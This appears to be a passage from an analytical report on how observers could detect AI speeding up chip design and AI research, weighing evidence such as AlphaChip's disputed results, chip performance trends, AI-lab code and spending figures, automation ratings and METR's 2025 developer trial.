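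Revenue figures are firmer, but they depend on many things besides how useful AI is. Synopsys's revenue rose about 42% in the quarter it reported in August 2026, to $2.48 billion. Almost all of the increase came from Ansys, a simulation company it bought in 2025, which contributed $711 million. Synopsys's EDA revenue grew 8.5%, compared with 16% a year earlier, though the company expected growth to return to double digits. Cadence's revenue grew 14% in 2025, and in February 2026 it forecast about 12% for the year. So neither company's growth had clearly accelerated.

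Even if EDA sales grew faster, the cause would be ambiguous. Cadence separates "AI for Design" (AI that helps engineers) from "Design for AI" (chips for running AI). Both raise EDA sales, but only the first belongs to the hardware loop. Ghazi said AI customers were starting new chip designs at an accelerating rate. Each new design needs software even if nobody uses AI on it. Agents also run the underlying tools much more often than people do, so a customer may buy more licenses for the same chip.

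EDA revenue is also slow to respond. Cadence expected its AI features to take one or two contract cycles to pay off commercially, according to StatementDog's October 2025 transcript, *益華電腦 (CDNS) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. If a contract lasts three years, the payoff would take three to six years, and chips designed with those features may be on sale by then.

### AlphaChip and its critics

Google's AlphaChip, which designs chip layouts, has the longest-running public record of AI use in an AI company's own chips. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*. A chip block contains some large parts, mostly memory, and a huge number of tiny logic cells. AlphaChip places the large parts one at a time on a grid. Conventional software then fits the cells around them and estimates how long and crowded the wires will be, and reinforcement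 learning uses those estimates to improve the next attempt. Google first trained the system on earlier TPU blocks so that it would not have to learn each new one from scratch. In under six hours, it produced layouts that the researchers judged as good as or better than those of human experts, who needed months.

In a 2024 post, *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, Google DeepMind gave results for three generations of TPU:

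| Chip | Blocks that AlphaChip laid out | Average reduction in wire length compared with Google's engineers |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | 10 | 3.2% |
| TPU v5p | 15 | 4.5% |
| Trillium (v6e) | 25 | 6.2% |

Other chip researchers doubted that the method beat existing software. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the parts that Google had not released and tested the result on public designs. In their *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, the method often did worse than human experts, a commercial Cadence tool and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s. Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, argued that the 2021 paper lacked proper comparisons with leading commercial tools, and that the method had a head start because it used component positions that a commercial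 tool had already computed. Markov worked at Synopsys, which sells competing software.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the San Diego team had not tested their method as published. The team had skipped the training on earlier blocks, used a twentieth as many processes to gather practice layouts and half as many GPUs, and stopped before the system had finished learning. Its test designs were also for much older manufacturing technology than Google's. Goldie and her colleagues said that removing the supposed head start did not make the layouts worse. Nobody outside Google could exactly repeat the training on earlier blocks, because Google had used confidential TPU blocks.

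The reply weakens the San Diego result as a test of AlphaChip, but it doesn't fill the gap that Markov pointed to. Google compared AlphaChip with its own engineers. If a commercial tool would also have shortened the wires by 6%, Trillium is no better than it would have been without AlphaChip, and Google only saved some engineering time. The record is strong evidence that Google used AI on its chips over several generations (level 1), but the evidence that the chips beat their baseline (level 2) is disputed. Google has not published how much the shorter wires sped up a TPU or a Gemini training run.

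### Claims from individual chip projects

AlphaEvolve's simplified TPU circuit has the same weakness, since synthesis tools found the improvement independently. The agent's larger gains were in software. Besides the Gemini kernel and the 0.7% of computing resources recovered by better scheduling, the 2025 white paper reports that AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel for attention, a core operation in language models, by 32%. It edited the low-level code that a compiler had generated for the chip, which is research labor too. Someone measuring how fast Google's chips ran real models could easily credit better chip design with gains that came from better code.

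Even the scheduling gain would be invisible from outside. If Google's computing capacity doubled every year, 0.7% would be less than four days' growth.

The earliest case of AI-designed circuits in chips later used to train leading models comes from Nvidia. *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Raiman and Godil, 2022) describes a system that designs adders and similar circuits. Its best 64-bit adder took up 25% less area than one from a leading EDA tool at the same speed. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, contain nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits. Developers trained many of the leading models of 2023 and 2024 on H100s, so AI had contributed to AI chips before coding agents were in wide use. But the circuits came from a specialized system that did not depend on better language models, and Nvidia did not publish how much they improved the whole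 chip.

In a 2022 talk, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that whenever the company moved to a new factory process, about ten people spent most of a year redrawing its library of basic circuit cells. He said a couple of GPUs using reinforcement learning could do most of the job in a few days. This saves a lot of labor on one task, but chips would arrive sooner only if the library had been delaying them.

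OpenAI made the most prominent recent claim that AI sped up chip design in June 2026, when it and Broadcom unveiled the Jalapeño chip. OpenAI said the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, which it believed was a record for an advanced high-performance chip of this kind. It credited its own models with speeding up parts of the work, along with Broadcom's expertise and close cooperation between hardware and software engineers, but did not say how much time each saved. Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, noted that the companies disclosed few details.

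The nine-month figure also depends on when the design work is counted as starting. McKay reports in *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-design custom AI chips* that the two companies had been working together on chip designs for 18 months by October 2025. The Standard reported that OpenAI had samples running at their target power and performance when it announced the chip. If the factory needed at least three months to make them, tape-out came no later than March 2026, and the nine months before tape-out began no later than June 2025. The companies had been cooperating for over a year by then. Some of that time may have gone into other chips or general planning, but most published design times for other chips would probably include it.

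Jalapeño seems to be a good chip. Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Built an Nvidia-Beating Inference Chip in Nine Months* reports OpenAI's figure of up to 1.9 times more work per watt than the systems it was compared with, and Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reports gains in efficiency and throughput over Nvidia's Blackwell. But a chip built for one company's models should beat a general-purpose chip on those models, however much AI its designers used. Jalapeño is also built for inference, so it can speed up development of the next model only indirectly, for example by freeing other chips for training.

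Goldie and Mirhoseini have since left Google and founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to have AI design the chips that train better AI. Investors valued the company at $4 billion in January 2026. That valuation reflects what investors expect of the hardware loop. Ricursive would need a customer's chip and a fair comparison with existing tools to show that the loop works.

### First-silicon success and late projects

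If AI makes chip design better, more chips should work the first time. The Siemens and Wilson Research surveys track this as first-silicon success, the share of projects whose first chips from the factory are good enough for production. When the first chips aren't good enough, engineers have to revise the design and send it back to the factory, which is called a respin.

| Survey | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule |
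|---|---|---|
| Typical before 2022 | About 30% | About two-thirds |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 14.4% | 75% |
| 2026 | 5% | Most |

The 2022 figures come from Siemens EDA. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives the earlier averages and the 75% figure. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* reports the latest decline.

Part of the decline may reflect a change in who answered. Until 2022 the survey recruited from industry lists, including members of Siemens's own training site. Since 2024 it has used a sample provider and screened people for relevant experience, a change that Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* treats as a break in the series. The drop from 14.4% to 5% came entirely after the break. About 320 of the 604 participants in 2026 worked on the chips in question rather than programmable ones.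 The standard error on the 5% figure is therefore about 1.2 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

First-silicon success therefore fell below its earlier trend as AI spread, although a working hardware loop should raise it. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants said they used AI in verification beyond trials. However, the survey counts older machine learning and optimization as AI, and only 9.0% said that AI was broadly integrated into their work.

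None of this shows that AI makes chips worse, since the first-silicon success rate might have fallen even further without it. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* points to more complicated systems, in which failures arise between hardware, software and security features that each work separately. Companies new to chip design are another likely cause. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* found the decline especially marked among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own.

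Comparing teams that use AI heavily with similar teams that don't would help, but the survey is too small for that. If 9% of the 320 chip participants had broadly integrated AI, that would be about 29 people. At a success rate of 5%, one or two of them would report success, and one more success would nearly double the rate.

Schedule overruns are harder to interpret because managers set the schedules. If AI saves four months but managers shorten the plan by six, the project will finish two months late even though AI helped. An observer needs the actual number of months from start to tape-out, which companies seldom publish.

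### Time between chip generations

Launch dates are public, but they are only a rough substitute for design times. Nvidia has introduced a new data-center architecture about every two years, with the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026. It now also sells improved versions in the years between. Google's gap between TPU announcements, by contrast, shrank from about two years to one, with v4 in 2021, v5e in 2023, Trillium in 2024 and Ironwood in 2025.

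Google was using AlphaChip during this period, but a company can launch chips more often without designing any of them faster. If each chip takes a team three years, three teams with staggered starts can launch one every year. Demand for AI gave Google a reason to pay for more teams. Shorter gaps between launches are useful evidence of faster design only if the number of engineers stayed about the same.

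### Performance per dollar and per watt

The final outcome of the loop is cheaper computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the AI chip performance that a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. The 90% confidence interval, 36% to 66% a year, is too wide to show a moderate change in pace.

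Growth was also uneven, running at 6% a year until mid-2024 and then at roughly 100% a year as buyers switched from the H100 to Blackwell. This acceleration is weak evidence that AI sped up chip design, because Nvidia unveiled Blackwell in March 2024 and had done most of the design work before any chip-design agents were on sale.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016. That is an improvement of about 49% a year over nine years (37^(1/9) ≈ 1.49), the same as the rate since 2023. This compares only two chips, but it gives no sign that performance per dollar has departed from its earlier trend.

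The series ends in the fourth quarter of 2025 because later sales estimates are incomplete, so in December 2026 its latest data point was almost a year old.

Pricing can also distort average performance per dollar. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin, but prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to obtain them. A dollar spent on a TPU v6e therefore buys 5.88 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100 at its 2025 price, while a dollar spent on a GB300 buys 2.33 times as much. If buyers moved half of their GB300 spending to the TPU, the average would rise 76%, from 2.33 to 4.1, even though no one had designed a better chip.

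Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that performance per watt doubled about every two years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still put the improvement at roughly 40% a year in 2026. The 2024 analysis came out before Nvidia's Blackwell chips went on sale, so they offer a rough test of the trend. The H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per second per watt. By Nvidia's specifications, the Blackwell-based GB200, which followed about two years later, performs around 2.1 × 10¹², a 1.5-fold improvement compared with the doubling expected from the trend.

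Axios reports that Blackwell delivers up to 50 times more performance per watt than Hopper. Figures like this usually come from comparing whole systems on a favorable task, with different software and number formats. They may be accurate for a customer who runs that task, but they don't belong on the same trend line as chip specifications.

### When a six-month saving would show

Suppose AI cuts a chip's design phase from 24 months to 18, and the team starts in January 2027. The table uses the earlier assumption of 9 to 12 months from tape-out to volume production.

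| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Design starts | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Tape-out | January 2029 | July 2028 |
| Volume production | October 2029 to January 2030 | April to July 2029 |

A buyer would benefit 27 to 30 months after the project began, but could tell that the new chip was early only if the company had published a roadmap before it began using AI. Dated roadmaps are worth saving because they are the closest thing to a baseline that chip companies publish.

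Saving six months of design time also might not make the chip arrive sooner. Teams design for a particular factory process and type of memory, and if either is not ready until October 2029, an earlier tape-out doesn't help. Or the team could spend the six months improving the design. The chip would then arrive on the original date with better performance, and someone who tracked only design times would miss the gain.

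A single early chip hardly affects the trend. At 49% improvement a year, a chip released six months early is 22% better than others sold at that time, or 0.29 doublings. That is about the same size as the 0.3 doublings of noise assumed earlier for chip performance.

Now suppose the saving is permanent, one team designs its chips one after another, and every generation brings the usual gain. New chips then arrive every 18 months instead of every 24, so performance per dollar grows by about 70% a year instead of 49%. That adds 0.19 doublings a year to the slope, and the slope-detection formula gives a wait of about 5.6 years after the first early chip. The change would become detectable in the trend around the start of 2035, eight years after AI began to help. If five designers sped up together, pooling the data on their chips would bring detection forward to the second half of 2032.

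The chips would be in wide use long before then. Axios cites estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Blackwell went from almost nothing in 2024 to about half of all computing power in 2026, and that Rubin will account for more than half in 2027. Developers could train several generations of models on the early chips before the trend was clear.

### Other reasons that chips get better

Even a clear break in the trend would have several possible causes, and the known ones may leave little for AI to explain. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second and a GB200 about 5 × 10¹⁵, a gain of 2.5 times. Nvidia made both on closely related factory processes, but the GB200's Blackwell design joins two pieces of silicon in one package, each about as large as factory equipment can print. Doubling the silicon accounts for a factor of 2, which leaves a gain of about 1.25 times.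 The new chip also draws up to 1,200 watts instead of 700, which could explain the rest.

The next improvement, from the GB200 to the GB300, came from doing 1.5 times as many 4-bit operations a second, with no increase in 8-bit operations. Epoch AI's measure multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so doing twice as many operations of half the size doesn't raise a chip's score. But the measure uses each chip's best format, so the GB300 still scores higher because it is unusually fast at 4 bits. Developers benefit only if their models work well with 4-bit numbers.

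With Rubin, Nvidia is moving to a newer manufacturing process that fits roughly 1.4 times as many transistors into the same area. AI may have helped engineers with any of these changes, but the finished chips would have the same specifications either way.

Chip progress has also depended on a growing number of researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) studies Moore's law, the tendency for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. It estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing the research spending of semiconductor companies and their equipment suppliers by the pay of skilled workers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor density grew at a steady 35% a year, so each researcher's contribution to that growth rate fell by nearly 7% a year.

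80,000 Hours cites the same rise as a sign of how productive chip research is, and total output grew far faster than research effort. But keeping the growth rate constant took more and more people.

For detecting the hardware loop, this means that a steady trend is not the same as a trend without AI. If the old pattern continues and chip companies stop adding researchers, AI would have to make the existing ones about 7% more productive every year just to keep progress at its usual rate. A one-time researcher uplift of 1.3 would replace about four years of growth in staff, and performance per dollar would still rise by 49% a year. (The comparison is rough, because Bloom and colleagues measured transistor density, which depends more on factories than on circuit design.)

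An observer should therefore track the size of chip companies' research staff alongside chip performance. If progress held steady for several years while staffing stayed flat, something other than added researchers would have to be sustaining it, and AI would be a leading candidate. That test may not be possible soon, because Devgan expects Cadence's customers to hire more engineers even as they spend a larger share of their budgets on automation and computing.

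## Reading internal reports of AI research labor

Outsiders know more about AI's role in research than about its role in chip design, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish figures on how their own staff use AI. Most of these figures show how much work AI does (level 1 evidence). Only a few address whether people get more research done than they would have without AI (level 2). The table ranks the main kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest.

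| Evidence | What it measures | What can inflate it | What would check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Who wrote the code | Counting throwaway scripts; leaving pasted text out of the total | An audit of randomly chosen changes |
| Code merged per person | How much code the company accepts | Wordier code; work that nobody would otherwise have done | Defects, and how much of the code is still in use months later |
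| Staff surveys | How much staff think AI helps | Vague questions; enthusiasts answering more often | Timing the same people's work |
| Ratings of who leads a task | How much AI does with little human input | A lenient judge; many minor tasks | Blind ratings by outsiders |
| AI spending per researcher | How much AI people use | Free access; wasteful agents; list prices | Giving similar teams different budgets |
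| Controlled trials | How much difference AI makes to the same kind of work | Tasks or people that suit AI unusually well | Randomizing all of a team's work, not a chosen part |

### Share of code written by AI

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The two figures are compatible, since people are probably more willing to leave a throwaway script entirely to Claude.

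The 80% figure probably understates how much of the code Claude writes. Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's lines, and the remaining 20% includes code that other software generated automatically. A rough calculation also suggests the figure is too low. The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If 20% of that wasn't Claude's, that portion alone was 1.6 times (0.2 × 8) the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. Engineers who now spend much of their time directing agents are unlikely to be typing 60% more code by hand.

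Google's reported share of AI-written code depends on the definition used. In June 2024, its researchers reported that AI completed about 50% of code characters. Four months later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of new code. The lower figure didn't reflect a fall in AI's share, because the researchers had counted only characters that engineers accepted from AI or typed by hand, leaving out pasted code. Pichai's figure rose to over 30% in April 2025 and 75% in April 2026, but it's hard to know how much of that rise reflects the switch from autocomplete to agents that write whole changes.

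In a June 2025 interview, Pichai gave a more useful number than the code share, estimating that AI had raised Google's engineering velocity by about 10%. AI was writing over 30% of Google's new code at the time, a share at least three times as large as the gain in speed. Google has published speed estimates much less often than the code share.

### Code merged per person

Unlike a share, total output per person has no ceiling of 100%. Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. They reached about 2.5 times the baseline in the fourth quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Growth was 2.3-fold between the first two quarters and 1.4-fold between the last two. That is still very fast, but three quarters are too few to tell whether growth is slowing or one quarter was unusual. Anthropic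 also describes the baseline both as 2024 and as 2021 to 2025. Including 2025, when output was already rising, would make the multiples smaller.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. The company says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, which removes one motive for padding. But an agent can produce long code without anyone intending it, and eight times as much code may mean far less than eight times as much research.

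Some of the extra code also does work that people would never have started. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic saved four years of labor only if it would otherwise have assigned someone to the job for that long. A company that adds up such estimates will greatly overstate the time its staff gained.

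Code output has also jumped outside AI companies. Anthropic notes that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits (saved changes) in all of 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026, about 14 times the 2025 rate. Few people would say the world is getting 14 times as much useful software, so an eightfold increase at one company is hard to read as eight times the useful work.

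A measure of quality would help. Anthropic reports that staff correct or take over from Claude less and less often. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, up from 26% six months earlier. But a separate Claude model judged success, and a session it counts as successful can still leave code that causes trouble later. In a March 2026 note, METR reported that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark. That study tested older models, but its result is a reason to have people check a sample.

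The most direct check would be to re-examine merged code after six months and measure how much is still in use, how much has been rewritten and how many bugs it caused. Many staff at Anthropic thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. If they are right, the eightfold figure for 2026 should need a smaller correction for quality than the figures from late 2025.

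### Staff surveys

In a survey, people can compare what they do now with what they would have done without AI, a comparison that code counts leave out. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's newest model at the time, as without any AI. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so the estimate should exclude most of the extra cleanup and tooling.

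People working with AI can't observe what they would have produced without it, and those who haven't written code by hand for months may have forgotten how long it took. They may also think of the task where AI helped most. Anthropic expected the true uplift in March to be somewhat lower than fourfold, because respondents may not have thought carefully about such biases and because METR had found that developers can overestimate their gains from AI.

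METR's 2025 trial, described below, gives a rough idea of how large the error could be. Developers believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but their working time had increased by 19%. They overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.19 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, an estimated fourfold gain would shrink to about 2.7-fold. There is no strong reason to expect the same error with different people and much better tools, but this calculation shows that a survey can be badly wrong about the size of a gain and still be right that there is one.

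Surveys can also make AI look less useful than it is. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D. In that argument, the dangerous mistake is to underestimate what AI can do. METR's objections to the survey's size, wording and answer options therefore matter whether those flaws make AI look more useful than it is or less.

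A small sample is especially weak evidence that something is rare. Suppose 15 employees answer a survey and none thinks a model could replace a junior researcher. Even if 18% of all staff thought so, a random sample of 15 would include none of them about one time in 20.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. More fundamentally, it objected that the report left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it. METR said that on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. To agree that the risk was very low, it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. It recommended fixing the survey's weaknesses and adding other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning.

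Anthropic appears to have accepted at least some of this. METR published one review of the report as it first received it and another covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version, and it advised readers to use the original review. In discussing the March poll, Anthropic later cited METR's research on overestimation as a reason for caution. The poll had a respectable sample of 130 respondents, but they build and use the product, and none of them had measured what they were asked to estimate.

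### Ratings of who leads a task

A company can use its records to rate how much of each task AI did, which avoids asking people to imagine working without AI. Anthropic published such a measure, the Anthropic R&D automation index, in September 2026. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, which has listed more than sixty AI research tasks in a format modeled on O*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations into tasks. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely on its own. In between, AI assists, collaborates or leads. At AL4, AI can do most of a task from a high-level prompt, and people only supervise.

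IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, with 378 at the finest. Claude then investigated how people did these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

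By August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the collaboration level or above, and none was fully autonomous.

A steady improvement could produce the rise from under 1% to 26%, even though the change looks sudden. Suppose the tasks' automation levels follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a level. If the average rose by only about 0.84 of a level, the share of tasks above the "AI leads" threshold would go from 1% to 26%. The same rise in the average over the next six months would take the share to 85%. Over the previous six months, it would have been invisible in the share because almost no tasks were above the threshold yet. Publishing the share of tasks at every level for each month would let readers tell whether automation was speeding up or many tasks had crossed one threshold at about the same time.

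Using Claude as the judge could bias the results, because it may give Claude too much credit or rely on records in which agents describe their work in detail and people hardly describe theirs. The low figure for February is evidence against a constant bias. If the same judge rated both months and habitually mistook collaboration for leadership, it should have found more than 1% then too. However, the records may have changed. If agents wrote far more of the logs by August, they would have left more evidence of their own part in the work.

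The total also depends on how Anthropic weights the tasks. If every task counts equally, ten routine checks on a training run outweigh one decision about which model to train. And a list based on July's work leaves out any task that people did in February but had stopped doing by July, perhaps because AI had made it unnecessary.

Outsiders could check much of this without seeing all the records. If they rated 400 randomly chosen tasks without knowing Claude's ratings, they could estimate the share led by AI to within about 4 percentage points. Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organizations the same kind of access as its own risk-assessment teams and have them monitor measures like these.

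Such a check would be valuable because the index came out five days after Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and a high number supports that call. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stated aim was to narrow the gap between what AI companies know and what the public knows.

OpenAI has analyzed its own research by using Epoch AI's list of tasks to sort the tokens (pieces of text) its coding agents produce by kind of research work. Between January and August 2026, every category grew, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of the total. That fits Anthropic's view that people still do most of the goal-setting, but tokens are a poor measure of planning, because a decision to cancel a project takes one sentence even if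 the project's code took a million tokens.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's numbers can't be compared directly, because OpenAI sorts tokens by Epoch AI's list, while Anthropic applies Epoch AI's scale to a list of tasks drawn from its own records. If both companies used the same tasks and the same rules for weighting and rating them, their numbers would be comparable.

### AI spending per researcher

A company's billing system can record AI use without relying on anybody's judgment. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that would come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year, respectively. By November, the heaviest users had reached as much as $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen,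 2026).

This is strong evidence that AI has become a large input to OpenAI's research. When a company short of computing power lets agents use it, less is left for training models or serving customers. But the researchers don't pay for the computing power. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own use is meant to show how people use agents when cost, access and training are mostly not a problem. A researcher with free access may run five agents on the same bug and keep one answer, which would make spending five times as high as with one agent while still fixing only one bug.

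The median researcher's $600 a day of AI use is calculated at list prices. If OpenAI can supply a dollar's worth of AI for 20 cents, that use costs it $120 a day, though $600 is closer to the true cost if OpenAI has to turn paying customers away. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so we can learn little from the median about the scientists who design new training methods.

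OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median AI use in the research department, measured by the amount of text the models produced, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, doubling about every five weeks. OpenAI describes the median researcher's use at the start of 2026 as modest, so people adopting agents for the first time account for much of the increase. OpenAI has not suggested that research output rose by a similar factor.

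An agent also produces far more text than a chatbot for the same amount of help. Suppose a researcher gets 50 answers of 500 tokens each from ChatGPT and has one agent session of 500,000 tokens. The agent produced 95% of the text, though the researcher may have learned more from the chatbot's answers. This helps explain why OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, accounts for 99.8% of the text that employees get from OpenAI's models, as Axios reports.

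OpenAI has also reported that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. At 8 hours per workday, that is about 25 hours of agent time, roughly what each person would use by keeping one agent running day and night. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that works all night on a failed approach adds as much to the total as one that works all night and finishes the job.

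In its November follow-up, OpenAI classed agent use as an input to research, and experiments and capability scores as outputs. To test how the input affects the outputs, a company could give similar teams different AI budgets for a month and compare what they finish. Outages would be an easier test. If Codex stopped working for a week and the number of useful experiments hardly fell, most of the spending was probably not essential. A very short outage would prove little, because people can postpone work.

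### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that the company would have an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026. OpenAI said on September 6, in the same post as its spending figures, that it had reached this goal by its own measurements. It defined an automated research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

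This definition is easier to meet than the word "intern" suggests, because it leaves people to choose the tasks and doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may get. OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. That is consistent with working "under human direction", but a system that needs help with most day-long tasks saves less of a supervisor's time than one that doesn't.

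OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If agents clearly succeed at 40 tasks out of 100, for example, clearly fail at 20, and the other 40 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. A rising rate is still informative if the uncertain share stays about the same, so that share is worth publishing too.

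In the November figures, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, Udinmwen reports. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Whether to call OpenAI's system an intern therefore depends on which tasks a team needs done. Success rates on a fixed set of tasks, published every few months, would be more useful for detecting the research-labor loop than the company's announcement that it had met a goal.

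### Tests with a fixed task

A company can compare AI models more fairly by giving them all the same task. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up the training code for a small AI model without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

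The comparison between models is good evidence of improvement, because they all start from the same code. But the size of the gain depends on how inefficient that code is, and Anthropic warns against reading the gain as a real-world training speed-up. Engineers have already spent years optimizing the code for their largest models, so a 52-fold gain isn't available there. The Gemini kernel that AlphaEvolve made 23% faster is a better guide to the gains still possible in such code.

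Another of Anthropic's tests measures research judgment. The company found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest the next step. A Claude judge that could see how the session turned out compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. The best model in November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

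These percentages would be much lower across ordinary research, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the person had gone wrong. It also tested 127 moments when the person's next step was already strong, and the models' suggestions beat the person's only about 20% of the time. If researchers make strong choices 90% of the time, a model that scores 20% on those moments and 64% on the rest would have the better idea about 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 64 = 24% of the time. That could still be useful if the researcher can recognize which suggestions are better.

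Anthropic has also compared agents with people on a whole research project on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results. A group of Claude agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. The problem had a clear score that agents could test against repeatedly, so the result probably shows AI research labor close to its best.

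### METR's 2025 trial

None of these tests measures how much AI changes a person's normal work. To measure that, researchers need to assign AI at random, so that the people or tasks with AI don't otherwise differ from those without it. Google ran such a trial in 2024 with 96 of its engineers. They all worked on the same realistic coding task, and those with AI tools took about 21% less time, with a wide margin of error. The task was new to everyone, which may have favored AI.

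Between February and June 2025, METR tested 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks in open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers supplied the tasks, including bug fixes and new features, from their normal work. Each task took about two hours on average.

Before starting each task, developers estimated how long it would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether to allow AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tools they liked, and most chose Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

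| Who estimated the effect of AI | Change in time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists, forecasting the result | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts, forecasting the result | 38% less |
| The developers, before the trial | 24% less |
| The developers, after the trial | 20% less |
| METR's measurement | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from about 2% to 39%, so its size was uncertain, but a 20% speed-up was very unlikely. The recordings suggested some causes. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and correcting the ones they accepted. They also knew a lot about their projects that they had never written down, so the AI often lacked that information.

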